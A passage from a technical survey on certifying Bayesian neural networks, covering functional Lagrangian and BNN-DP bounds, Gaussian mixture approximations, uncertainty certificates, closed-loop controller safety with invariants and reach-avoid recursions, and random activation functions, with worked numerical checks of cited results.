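The functions $\lambda_k$ generalize Lagrange multipliers, which penalize violations of a constraint in proportion to their size. Here the penalty can depend on the activations in any way, hence the name "functional Lagrangian". An optimizer adjusts the functions to minimize the bound. A poor choice loosens the bound, but the bound remains valid as long as the final maxima are exact or overestimated.

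The bound is exact if $\lambda_L = c$ and each earlier function is the average of the next one, $\lambda_k(x_k) = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_{k+1}(X_{k+1}) \mid x_k]$. Every part except the first is then zero, and the first is the highest true average over $T$. These functions are intractable to compute in general, so Berrada and colleagues mostly use linear ones. The last maximum still takes a lot of computation, because the amount grows as $3^d$ with the number of classes $d$, and $3^{10}$ is already 59,049.

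An example from the paper illustrates the gain from a linear function. A quantity $X$ follows a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off outside $[0, 1]$, and the task is to bound the average of $e^{-X}$ from above. The worst case is $X = 0$, which gives a bound of 1. With $\lambda(x) = -0.632x$, the bound becomes

$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1}\big(e^{-x} + 0.632x\big) - 0.632\,\mathbb{E}[X] = 1 - 0.632 \times 0.540 = 0.659.$$

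The true average is 0.607. The paper's bound of 0.37 is below this because its calculation does not account for the cut-off lowering the mean of $X$ from 1 to 0.540. The general theorem does not depend on this example. In the experiments, each weight is cut off equally on both sides, which leaves its mean unchanged.

### Why the posterior has to be clipped

The maxima are taken over all activations that can occur. If the weights are Gaussian, the activations are unbounded, and a linear function has no maximum over an unbounded range. Berrada and colleagues therefore clip each weight's distribution at three standard deviations from its mean.

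Adams and colleagues object that the resulting bounds do not hold for the original posterior. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, they calculate that the clipped region contains only 0.1% of the probability.

The objection is correct for a system that samples from the full Gaussian. A developer can instead deploy the clipped posterior, so that the proof covers exactly the BNN in use. Clipping further out would help in both cases. At five standard deviations, the region contains about 94% of the probability even for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and one could allow for the other 6% in the same way as for networks outside the weight boxes.

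On the first 500 MNIST test images, the functional Lagrangian certified more of the clipped BNNs' decisions than linear bound propagation did:

| Hidden layers | Largest change to a pixel | Linear bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1×256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| 1×512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2×256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2×512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
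| 2×1024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

Linear propagation took about 17 seconds per image, and the functional Lagrangian added almost nine minutes. The tests used the BNNs with very narrow posteriors from the 2020 paper, so the results provide little evidence about BNNs with substantial uncertainty.

### Averaging one layer at a time

BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, works with the full Gaussian posterior. The letters DP stand for dynamic programming, which splits a problem into stages and solves them from the last to the first. Let $h$ be the softmax for classification, or the identity function for regression. The method defines one function for each layer:

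$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(W^{(K+1)} z + b^{(K+1)})\big], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_k(\sigma(W^{(k)} z + b^{(k)}))\big]$$

$V_k(z)$ is the average final prediction if the activations after layer $k$ are $z$. Working back to the input gives $V_0(x)$, the BNN's exact averaged prediction. The same recursion defines the ideal functions in the functional Lagrangian. BNN-DP encloses these functions between upper and lower bounds, whereas Berrada and colleagues replace them with simpler functions and use the maxima to account for the mismatch.

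The recursion also assumes that weights in different layers are independent. Suppose a network computes $w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1)$ and each weight is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If the weights are independent, the average output is 0. If they are always equal, the output is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.5. The recursion would return 0 in both cases, because it averages over $w_2$ as if it were independent of the activations. Adams and colleagues note that their theorem extends to correlated layers if the recursion handles the correlated weights separately. For HMC, the method averages bounds on the individual sampled networks.

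For a given $z$, each weighted sum is Gaussian, and its mean and variance follow from those of the weights. In regression, $V_K$ is linear, so the formula for the average ReLU gives $V_{K-1}$ exactly. A regression network with one hidden layer therefore has a closed-form average at each individual input, and only the range of inputs in $T$ requires an approximation.

If $w$ is standard normal and $x$ lies in $[1, 2]$, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ has an average output of $0.399x$, which ranges from 0.399 to 0.798. A method that clips $w$ at ±3 and takes the worst-case weight gives an output range of 0 to 6. Adams and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to averaging over each layer's uncertainty instead of taking its worst case.

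The average ReLU is a convex function of $m$ and $s$, so a tangent plane bounds it from below and a suitable higher plane bounds it from above. For example, when $s = 1$ and $m$ is between $-1$ and $1$, the tangent at $m = 0$ is $0.399 + 0.5m$, and the line through the endpoints is $0.583 + 0.5m$. The average lies between these lines, which are 0.184 apart.

Deeper layers are harder because their activations are unbounded, so a single linear bound would be very loose. BNN-DP therefore divides the activation space into a main box, which holds most of the probability, and the region outside it. It uses a separate linear bound on each part, which makes the bounds piecewise linear, and weights each bound by the probability of its part. The main box can be much smaller than a box of weights. In the earlier example of a unit that sums 512 uncertain weights, the weight box allowed the sum to shift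 by about $2{,}500\sigma$. A box of sums that holds 90% of the probability for 512 such units needs to extend only about $84\sigma$.

The unbounded region needs its own bound. For a positive mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the paper bounds a ReLU's contribution from the tail above some point by $m/2 + s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The paper incorrectly states this bound for any starting point. For $m = 10$, $s = 1$ and a tail that starts at 0, the contribution is about 10, but the formula gives about 5.4. The bound holds if the tail starts at or above the mean, so an implementation has to check that condition.

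For classification, the method also divides the space of final scores into regions and takes the lowest and highest probability of each class in each region. If the scores have a 0.95 probability of falling in a region where the correct class has a probability of at least 0.8, the averaged probability of that class is at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The arithmetic is the same as for weight boxes, but the score space has only one dimension per class.

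If the regions are not split further, the running time is polynomial in the number of layers and the number of units per layer. Splitting can take exponential time, but almost all the experiments needed only two regions per hidden layer.

### BNN-DP compared with the functional Lagrangian

Adams and colleagues compared the two methods on regression and image classification, averaging over 100 test points in each case. They ran the functional Lagrangian with posteriors clipped at three and at five standard deviations.

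In regression, a narrower certified range for the mean output is better. On Kin8nm, a data set of readings from a simulated robot arm with eight links, BNN-DP gave a width of 0.044 for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and input changes of up to 0.01. The functional Lagrangian gave a width of 0.3 when clipped at three standard deviations and 0.7 at five. The running times were similar.

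Both methods give wider bounds for deeper networks. On Kin8nm, with three hidden layers of 256 units and input changes of no more than 0.0005, the range was 69 wide for BNN-DP and more than 3 million wide for the functional Lagrangian. Even BNN-DP's range was more than a thousand times wider than the range for the small network.

In classification, the measure is the largest input change for which the method can prove that the decision stays the same. This is a lower bound on the change the BNN can actually withstand, so larger is better. On Fashion-MNIST, Adams and colleagues report that BNN-DP's lower bounds were 93% better on average and that it was around 1,000 times faster. The rounded values for the eight networks they list give an average improvement of 86% over clipping at five standard deviations. With one hidden layer of 64 units, the certified change was 0.0128 for BNN-DP and 0.0077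 for clipping. With three such layers, it was 0.0015 for BNN-DP and 0.0006 for clipping.

On convolutional networks, the functional Lagrangian certified larger changes than BNN-DP. For one Fashion-MNIST network, it certified a change of 0.00112 with the posterior clipped at five standard deviations, while BNN-DP certified 0.00065. The functional Lagrangian took 546 seconds on average, and BNN-DP took 3.7. Its larger certified changes are hard to interpret because it verified a clipped posterior and BNN-DP verified the full one.

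### Replacing the output distribution with a Gaussian mixture

The output of a BNN at a given input is a random variable with a complicated distribution. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates this distribution by a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of Gaussian distributions, and bounds the error in 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The means of the two distributions differ by at most this distance. So do the averaged probabilities they give for each class, because softmax probabilities change more slowly than the scores they are computed from.

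The method follows the distribution through the network one layer at a time:

1. Start with the weighted sums in the first layer, which are Gaussian for a fixed input.
2. Replace their distribution with a finite set of points, each carrying the probability of the region closest to it.
3. Apply the activation function to each point.
4. Combine each point with the next layer's random weights. Every point produces one Gaussian, so the result is a mixture.
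5. Merge similar components to keep the mixture small, and repeat from step 2.

For a standard normal sum, the best two-point approximation places probability one half on each of $\pm 0.798$, and its distance from the original distribution is 0.603. After a ReLU, the points become 0.798 and 0, and their average is 0.399, which matches the true average. The guaranteed error is therefore much larger than the actual error. A grid of 100 points reduces the guaranteed distance to at most 0.047.

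Steps 2 and 5 add errors, which each later layer can magnify. If each layer adds 0.05 and multiplies the total by up to 3, the bound is 0.15 after one hidden layer, 0.6 after two and 1.95 after three. Adams and colleagues (2024) proved that using more points and components can make the bound as small as desired, but the computation grows with depth. Like BNN-DP, the method assumes that the layers are independent. The weights do not have to be Gaussian, but other distributions need an additional approximation.

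The guarantee covers a finite list of inputs, so it does not establish decision robustness over a box $T$, which contains infinitely many inputs. But it describes the whole output distribution at the listed inputs, including its spread. The researchers also use the method in reverse, adjusting a network's prior until its outputs resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process.

### Certifying that a network stays unsure

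A BNN should give uncertain predictions on inputs unlike its training data. An attacker may try to alter such an input so that the prediction becomes confident. Upper bounds on the averaged class probabilities can rule this out. If every class's upper bound is below a threshold $\tau$ for all inputs in $T$, no permitted change can produce a confident prediction. The threshold must exceed one divided by the number of classes, because the probabilities add up to 1.

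Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN on MNIST digits and tested it on 1,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. With $\tau = 0.4$, they reported that the BNN stayed uncertain on average for pixel changes of up to 0.06, but they could guarantee nothing at 0.10. For the two-class traffic-sign network, they set $\tau = 0.55$, so both probabilities had to stay between 0.45 and 0.55. They reported certificates for 398 of 400 images of random noise, 8 of 10 nonsense signs and 9 of 10 foreign signs.

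These results come from the same kind of weight boxes as the robustness certificates. An upper bound of 0.55 requires boxes that hold at least 45% of the posterior probability, so the same doubt applies to these results.

A certificate of uncertainty is also of little use unless the network is confident about familiar inputs. A BNN that always gave each of two classes a probability of 0.5 would pass every such test. Berrada and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how well the network's confidence (its highest class probability) separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. They use certified upper bounds on the confidence for unfamiliar images to compute a guaranteed AUC that holds under attack.

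Their first BNN was trained on digits and had to recognize images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, as unfamiliar. Its weights were again clipped at three standard deviations. For pixel changes of up to 0.01, bound propagation guaranteed an AUC of 55.4% and the functional Lagrangian 65.0%. When the researchers attacked the network, its AUC was 86.9%, so the true worst-case AUC lies between 65.0% and 86.9%. For changes of up to 0.05, the guarantee fell to 36.1%.

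The largest convolutional network in these tests used dropout, which makes its activations random. It was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting images from CIFAR-100. The functional Lagrangian raised the guaranteed AUC from 0% to 29.5% for changes of up to 0.001. This is progress for the bounding method, but the result is not yet useful in practice because random guessing guarantees 50%.

More expressive multipliers can improve such guarantees. In a related test with fixed weights and random input noise, linear multipliers gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.6%. Adding an exponential term, which captures more about the noise distribution than just its mean, raised this to 23.2%.

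### Choosing a method

| Method | Quantity bounded | Posteriors allowed | Largest network tested | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight partition | Average class probabilities over $T$ | Any for which box probabilities can be calculated, including HMC samples | 471,000 parameters, with doubtful results | Probability outside the boxes, and a separate worst case in each box |
| Functional Lagrangian | Average difference between class probabilities, or average confidence, over $T$ | Limited range, independent layers | About 1.9 million weights, clipped | Simple multipliers and wide activation ranges |
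| BNN-DP | Average output or class probabilities over $T$ | Gaussian with independent layers; also finite lists of networks | About 407,000 weights among fully connected image classifiers | Linear bounds that loosen with each layer |
| Gaussian mixture | Distance to a known distribution at chosen inputs | Independent layers, finite variance | Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 | Approximation errors that later layers magnify |

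The certified margin matters in deployment because a system with a Gaussian posterior averages a limited number of sampled networks. Suppose a proof shows that the exact average for the correct class is at least 0.63. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent draws falls to 0.5 or below with probability at most $e^{-2n \times 0.13^2}$. For an input chosen independently of the draws, 409 networks reduce this probability to at most one in a million. If the certified average is only 0.51, the same guarantee requires about 69,000 networks for each prediction.

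## Networks that act repeatedly: safety over many steps

A vehicle's controller makes many decisions a second, and each one affects its next input. One poor output can move the vehicle into a state outside the input set $T$, where a proof about single predictions no longer applies. A proof that a whole run is safe must therefore cover the loop formed by the network and its surroundings.

A BNN in a control loop can serve as the controller or as the dynamics model. As a controller, or policy, it receives the current state and returns an action, and known equations give the next state. As a dynamics model, it predicts the next state from the current state and action, and engineers use it to design or test a separate controller.

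A network acting in a loop with a physical system is difficult to verify even when all its weights are fixed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that some tools analyse the network and the physical system separately and then have to account for two kinds of approximation, while others encode both in one optimization problem.

### Drawing the weights once or at every step

Suppose a sampled network has a 0.99 probability of keeping the system inside a safe region from every state in that region. If the system draws one network and keeps it, a run of any length is safe with probability at least 0.99. If the system draws a new network independently at every step, the guarantee for 100 steps falls to $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37.

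If the weights are drawn once and reused at every step, the probability of safety stays at 0.99 only because that figure is a probabilistic robustness, meaning the probability that a single draw is safe in every state the network may reach later. A pointwise probability applies to each state separately, so it would not guarantee 0.99 over all the steps together.

Redrawing the weights at every step can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a position starts at 0 and changes by $w$ at every step, where $w$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Any position beyond 5 in either direction is unsafe. If $w$ is drawn once and kept, the position moves steadily in one direction and always becomes unsafe at the sixth step. With a new draw at every step, the moves partly cancel, and the position stays safe for ten steps with probability 0.87.

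A controller's software determines whether the weights are redrawn at each step or drawn once and kept for the whole run. The real system that a dynamics model describes usually follows one fixed set of laws, and the posterior represents uncertainty about which set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) compares both options and associates keeping one model per trial with dynamics that do not change over time. *SJEPA* (2026) also keeps one sampled model for each simulated run, because redrawing would add variation over time that the real system lacks. It warns that a model with well-calibrated one-step predictions can still be badly calibrated over many steps.

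*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that sampling the model's parameters at every step overestimates the variance of the real environment. This is consistent with the example above, where the real position follows a straight line. Redrawing the parameters at every step adds randomness that the real path doesn't have, but it also hides how far the position can drift.

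### A region that the system never leaves

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues verify BNN controllers for an unlimited number of steps in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They begin with a box of weights centred on the posterior means. They then look for an invariant, which is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every initial state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
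- No network in the box can move the system out of it in one step.

A run starts inside the invariant and each step keeps it there, so by induction the system never becomes unsafe. This holds whether the controller draws its weights once or at every step, provided every draw comes from the box.

For example, suppose a system has a single state variable $x$ that grows by 20% per step without control, and the controller subtracts $wx$, so that the next state is $(1.2 - w)x$. If $w$ lies in $[0.2, 2.2]$, the factor $1.2 - w$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the state never moves farther from zero and the interval $[-1, 1]$ of states is an invariant. If the posterior for $w$ is Gaussian with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5, the interval for $w$ extends two standard deviations either side of the mean and holds 95% of the probability.

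A controller that draws $w$ once from this posterior is therefore safe forever with probability at least 0.95. If it redraws $w$ at every step, the chance that 100 draws all fall in the box is below 1%. The true probability of safety is much higher, because the state usually shrinks quickly, but this proof does not establish it. Rejecting every draw outside the box, which Lechner and colleagues call recalibration, makes the controller safe with certainty in both cases.

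For a neural controller, the invariant is harder to find, so they train a second, deterministic network $g$ to represent it. The states with $g(x) \ge 0$ form the candidate. The method repeats the following steps:

1. Train $g$ to give positive values to sampled initial states and negative values to sampled unsafe states.
2. Use a solver to search for a state inside the candidate and a weight vector in the box that together lead outside it.
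3. Search for initial states outside the candidate and unsafe states inside it.
4. Add any counterexample to the training data and return to step 1. If there are none, the proof is complete.

Even if training produces a poor candidate, the proof remains sound because the solver checks every state and every weight vector in the box. The method starts with a small box and enlarges it until the proof fails or time runs out. The pseudocode returns "Unsafe" when time runs out, but this only means the method found no proof.

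### The systems tested

Lechner and colleagues tested three systems: a linear system that is unstable without control, an inverted pendulum that must not tip over, and an agent that must avoid an approaching intruder. The systems have two or three state variables, and every controller has 16 hidden units. Each controller has two versions, one with uncertain weights only in the output layer and one with uncertain weights in all layers.

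The table gives the largest box they proved safe for each controller. The values in the last column come from applying the product formula for independent Gaussian weights to the published network sizes, counting biases as weights.

| System | Uncertain weights | Half-width of the box | Time | Posterior probability in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, output layer | 17 | 2 standard deviations | 760 s | 0.45 |
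| Linear, all layers | 65 | 0.5 | 96 s | about $10^{-27}$ |
| Pendulum, output layer | 17 | 2 | 40 s | 0.45 |
| Pendulum, all layers | 65 | 1.5 | 877 s | 0.00009 |
| Collision avoidance, output layer | 51 | 2 | 154 s | 0.09 |
| Collision avoidance, all layers | 115 | 1.5 | 225 s | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Without retraining on counterexamples, the method succeeded for only one of the six controllers, with a box of 0.2 standard deviations. The results in the table also relied on simulations from random states, which gave $g$ a better starting point. Without these simulations, the method found no invariant for collision avoidance.

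The last column also gives a lower bound on the probability that a single network, drawn from the original posterior and used at every step, stays safe forever. This bound is 45% for the pendulum with an uncertain output layer. It is close to zero for the controllers with uncertainty in all layers, so their safety guarantee depends almost entirely on recalibration.

### What recalibration removes

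Lechner and colleagues give several reasons for truncating the posterior. Gaussian weights are unbounded, so a BNN normally has some probability of producing an unsafe action, which makes it "unsafe by default". They consider even a 99.9% guarantee insufficient for a vehicle sold by the million. Simulations cannot establish safety for all time because they cover only a finite period. The case for truncation is stronger when the weights are redrawn at each step, because a system whose chance of failure per step never drops below some positive level will eventually fail with certainty.

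The share of probability removed exaggerates how much the distribution changes, because one weight outside its interval excludes the whole draw. Cutting a Gaussian at two standard deviations from its mean reduces its standard deviation by only 12%, compared with 26% for a cut at 1.5 and 72% for a cut at 0.5. The linear system needed the cut at 0.5 when all its weights were uncertain, which removes 92% of each weight's variance.

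Recalibration is also easy when the weights are independent, because the software can redraw each weight separately until it falls within its interval. This takes fewer than three attempts per weight on average and produces the same distribution as rejecting whole weight vectors, which would take about $10^{27}$ attempts per accepted draw for that controller.

The recalibrated distribution keeps the relative probabilities of the weight vectors inside the box. If the original posterior is exact, the recalibrated distribution is the posterior that would result from a prior excluding everything outside the box. But the box comes from the posterior means and what the solver could prove, not from anyone's prior beliefs, so the data do not support the extra confidence.

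Whether this matters depends on the BNN's role. A controller's weights are a design choice, so a designer may exclude some of them for safety. However, excluding weights makes disagreement between sampled networks a weaker warning sign, which matters if the system hands control to a human when the networks disagree.

Removing weight vectors in the same way would be a mistake for a dynamics model. Suppose the data leave a 5% probability that a car's brakes are weak. Removing the weight vectors that represent weak brakes would allow a proof that the car always stops in time, but the real brakes would still have a 5% probability of being weak. Lechner and colleagues apply recalibration only to controllers and assume that the equations of the physical system are known.

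A simpler option for a controller is to install only the network with mean weights, which the same invariant proves safe because it lies at the centre of the box. Lechner and colleagues suggest that randomness is valuable while a controller is still learning, because it could try varied actions drawn from the safe box, with each training update kept within the box. They only sketch this algorithm, and they report box sizes and running times but not how recalibration affects the controller's performance or its uncertainty.

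### Working backwards from a goal

When the BNN is the dynamics model, the calculation has to include its uncertainty, so the result is a probability. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues bound the probability that a system reaches a goal within $N$ steps without first entering an unsafe state. They extended the method in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023).

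Let $G$ be the goal and $S$ the safe states outside it. The policy $\pi_k$ chooses the action at step $k$, and the symbols $\mathbf{1}_G$ and $\mathbf{1}_S$ equal 1 for states in the respective set and 0 elsewhere. The probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$ satisfies

$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\, p(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x), \mathcal{D})\, dx'.$$

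At the final step, only states in the goal count as successes. One step earlier, the success probability of a safe state is the average success probability of the states that might follow it, and so on back to the start.

This recursion requires the model to redraw its weights at every step. If the weights stayed fixed, earlier movements would contain information about them, and the current state alone would not determine the chance of success. Wicker and colleagues state this assumption and describe it as common, citing *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016). However, the algorithm in that paper draws the weights once for each simulated run and keeps them. As the drifting position shows, a bound for redrawn weights can be far too optimistic about a system whose laws are fixed but unknown.

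The integral has no closed form, so Wicker and colleagues divide the states into small cells and compute a lower bound $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$. Cells inside the goal get the value 1. For any other safe cell, the method chooses a threshold $v$ and looks for weight boxes in which every network moves every state in the cell to cells with a bound of at least $v$. If these boxes have total probability $P$, then

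$$K_k(q) = v \cdot \eta^n \cdot P.$$

The factor $\eta^n$ accounts for random noise in the movement. For each of the $n$ state variables, the proof covers only a range of noise that has probability $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.99$ and four variables, the factor is 0.961. If 95% of the networks move a cell straight into the goal, the cell's bound is $0.961 \times 0.95 = 0.913$. The bound for a cell one step further back is $0.913 \times 0.961 \times 0.95 = 0.833$.

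The noise factor alone limits how far ahead the method can certify safety. Even if all the sampled networks were safe, the method could certify a probability of at most 0.67 for a cell 10 steps from the goal, and at most 0.13 for one 50 steps away. A larger $\eta$ raises this limit, but the proof must then cover more extreme noise.

### Choosing actions that can be certified

The same recursion can produce a policy. For each cell and step, the method tries a list of actions and keeps the one with the highest lower bound. Wicker and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simulated object that has to move around obstacles on a plane. Its state consists of two position and two velocity variables, and the method tried 100 actions per cell. The BNN had 50 hidden units and was trained with HMC. The table compares policies from ordinary learning with the ones chosen for certification:

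| Obstacle course | Policy | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | States with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| One obstacle | Chosen for certification | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 80.5% | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| Three obstacles | Chosen for certification | 94% | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 81.5% | 0.189 | 19.3% |
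| Zigzag | Chosen for certification | 100% | 0.710 | 91.0% |

The new policies were easier to certify and succeeded more often. Wicker and colleagues suggest that ordinary training only penalized passing through obstacles, while the new method tried to rule it out.

Some of the bounds are hard to reconcile with the formula. On the course with one obstacle, the last two columns imply that the positive bounds average 0.976. But no state outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961, so the figures are consistent only if about 40% of the states with positive bounds are already in the goal.

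A higher bound can also reflect a more confident posterior rather than a safer policy. On the same course, the learned policy's average bound was 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with HMC. Variational inference's uncertainty estimates were 5 to 10 times smaller, and Wicker and colleagues note that the method tends to underestimate uncertainty. For the policies chosen for certification, the two bounds were similar, at 0.762 and 0.789.

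The 2021 experiments used variational inference and compared certified bounds with simulations from states near the goal. For a hovercraft, all 100 simulated runs succeeded, and the certified bound was 0.668. Changing the policy to improve the bound raised the bound to 0.971. For an object moving on a plane without obstacles, the simulated success rate rose from 0.738 to 0.986 and the bound from 0.444 to 0.960. These bounds come from Gaussian weight boxes, so the earlier doubts about such calculations apply to them, but not to the HMC results in the table.

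### The cost of more dimensions

Dividing each of $n$ state variables into $m$ intervals gives $m^n$ cells, and the method has to check every cell at every step. The course with one obstacle used $35 \times 35 \times 5 \times 5$, or 30,625 cells. Certifying a policy over 50 steps took about 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores, and finding a new policy took 8 hours.

Larger systems require a weaker property, which covers one step rather than a complete run. For a simulated car robot with 23 state variables, the 2021 paper certifies only that the next action does not move the robot away from its goal. In the later paper, a similar one-step bound was still about 0.5 for 48 dimensions.

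The bounds loosen as networks get deeper. With 12 units per layer, the average bound was 0.811 for one hidden layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer average to 0.867 but took 1.5 times as long.

Other methods avoid either the time limit or the redrawn weights. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025) tracks the distribution of states forward in time and bounds the error in Wasserstein distance. For contracting systems, in which nearby states move closer together, the error bound converges to a fixed value and the guarantee holds for unlimited time. The experiments include neural network dynamics, but the uncertainty comes from the initial state and added noise, not from the weights.

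*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna et al., 2025) treats the real system as fixed but unknown. The method draws possible systems from a posterior and uses them to construct a barrier certificate, a function that marks a boundary the system cannot cross. It then tests the certificate on additional sampled systems. If the certificate passes, it also holds for the real system with high probability. The method covers polynomial equations, not neural networks. Applying the same test to a BNN dynamics model would require a separate proof for each sampled network, but would not require assuming that the laws of motion change at every step.

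## Activation functions that are random by design

A network can also draw random numbers inside its activation functions. Some designers do this only during training, to prevent overfitting. Others keep the randomness at prediction time, because the spread of the outputs gives a rough measure of uncertainty. A safety proof then has to cover these random numbers as well as the weights.

A random activation function returns $\sigma(t, \xi)$, where $t$ is the weighted sum entering the unit and $\xi$ is a random value from a known distribution. The same $t$ can therefore give different outputs.

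### Random activations and random weights

Jospin and colleagues describe making a network random by giving it either random weights or random activations. In their example of random activations, each layer adds Gaussian noise to its weighted sums before applying the activation function. Random weights are more common, but random activations can need fewer parameters in variational inference.

They also show that a layer with Gaussian weights can be rewritten as a layer with fixed weights and Gaussian noise. Suppose a unit multiplies a value $z$ by a Gaussian weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The product is Gaussian with mean $z$ and standard deviation $0.5|z|$. Multiplying $z$ by a fixed weight of 1 and then adding zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.5|z|$ gives the same distribution.

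The two descriptions agree only for one input at a time. If the unit keeps one random weight, the product for $z = 2$ is twice the product for $z = 1$, whereas if it draws new noise for each input, the two results are independent. The rewriting therefore preserves the pointwise probability and the averaged prediction, but it can change $P_{\text{safe}}$, which depends on how one sampled network behaves across all of $T$.

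Label noise does not make an activation function random, because it belongs to the statistical model of the training labels and the network does not compute it or pass it to later layers. A verifier's linear bounds on a ReLU do not make it random either, since the function is known exactly and the gap between the bounds comes from the verifier's approximation. An activation function that hardware computes inaccurately is not random by design, because nobody chose the distribution of the errors.

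### The main forms

| Form | Output for a weighted sum $t$ | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + s\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$, standard normal |
| Dropout | $\frac{m}{1-p}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ | $m$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise |
| Random slope | $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ | $a$, uniform on an interval |
| Random function | $g(t) + s\varepsilon$ | The whole function $g$, and $\varepsilon$ |

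Shridhar, Lee and colleagues studied the first form in *ProbAct* (2019). The noise level $s$ can be fixed, for example at 0.5 or 1, or learned during training. On CIFAR-10, a version with a separately learned noise level for each unit was 88.9% accurate, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary ReLU network.

When all the units shared one trained noise level, it shrank towards zero after about 100 passes through the data. The researchers then replaced the random function with a plain ReLU, and the network was still more accurate than one trained with ReLUs from the start. A network deployed this way is deterministic, so it needs no special verification method.

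In dropout, dividing by $1-p$ keeps a unit's average output equal to its output without dropout. Like dropout, the random-slope function usually becomes deterministic after training. It draws a new slope at each training iteration but, as Shridhar and colleagues note, uses a fixed slope for testing.

The last form treats the activation function itself as unknown. Urban, Basalla and van der Smagt (2017), in *Gaussian Process Neurons Learn Stochastic Activation Functions*, draw $g$ from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before training, $g$ has mean zero, and its values at two points $t$ and $t'$ have the covariance

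$$k(t, t') = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length $\ell$ determines how smooth the function is. For $\ell = 1$, values at points 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995, and values at points 3 apart have a correlation of 0.011. Training infers distributions over $g$ and the weights from the data. Uncertainty about $g$ is therefore epistemic, like uncertainty about the weights, whereas the noise $\varepsilon$ remains no matter how much data there is.

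*Hybrid Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Probabilistic Layers* (Chang, 2021) splits such a layer into an ordinary linear layer followed by a random function $g$. This helps verification because only $g$ is random. But $g$ has a value at every point of an interval, so a proof has to bound the whole curve, and a finite list of random numbers does not describe it exactly. The methods below need such a list, so they do not apply directly to this form.

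### Shared noise and fresh noise

Let $\xi$ now stand for all the random values in the activation functions. If the system draws them once and keeps them, they act like additional weights, and

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w,\xi}\big(f^{w,\xi}(x) \in S \ \text{ for every } x \in T\big).$$

When activation functions are random, the safe boxes described earlier need limits on the noise as well as on the weights. If the noise and weights are independent, a box's probability is the probability of its weight part multiplied by that of its noise part. For example, a weight box with probability 0.9 and a noise box with probability 0.95 together contribute 0.855.

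Sampling also works with existing verifiers. Once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the term $s\varepsilon$ is a constant that only changes the biases of the next layer. Fixing a dropout mask removes some units. In both cases, each joint draw of weights and noise gives an ordinary network that these verifiers can check.

Most software, however, draws new noise on every pass. To see the difference, take a network with the output

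$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and an output is safe if it is at most 2. With shared noise, the network is safe on the whole interval exactly when $\varepsilon \le 2$, so $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.977$. With fresh noise, the lowest pointwise probability is also 0.977, at $x = 1$, but the chance that a hundred predictions there are all safe is only about 10%.

When the noise is redrawn for each input, requiring every input in $T$ to succeed at once is too strict to be useful. Each input in the example has at least a 0.003% chance of failure, so an endless series of independent draws would eventually include a failure. The useful guarantee is therefore the pointwise probability of success, as for a BNN that draws new weights for each prediction.

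A BNN may also keep its weights while redrawing its activation noise. One can then ask for the probability of drawing weights that are reliable at every input:

$$\mathrm{Prob}_w\Big(\inf_{x \in T} \mathrm{Prob}_{\xi}\big(f^{w,\xi}(x) \in S\big) \ge 1-\delta\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure rate the user will accept for a single prediction. The distinction no longer matters if the system averages over the noise and the weights, because the exact average at an input does not depend on which draws other inputs share.

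### Turning activation noise into extra inputs

If the weights are fixed, added noise enters the next weighted sum linearly:

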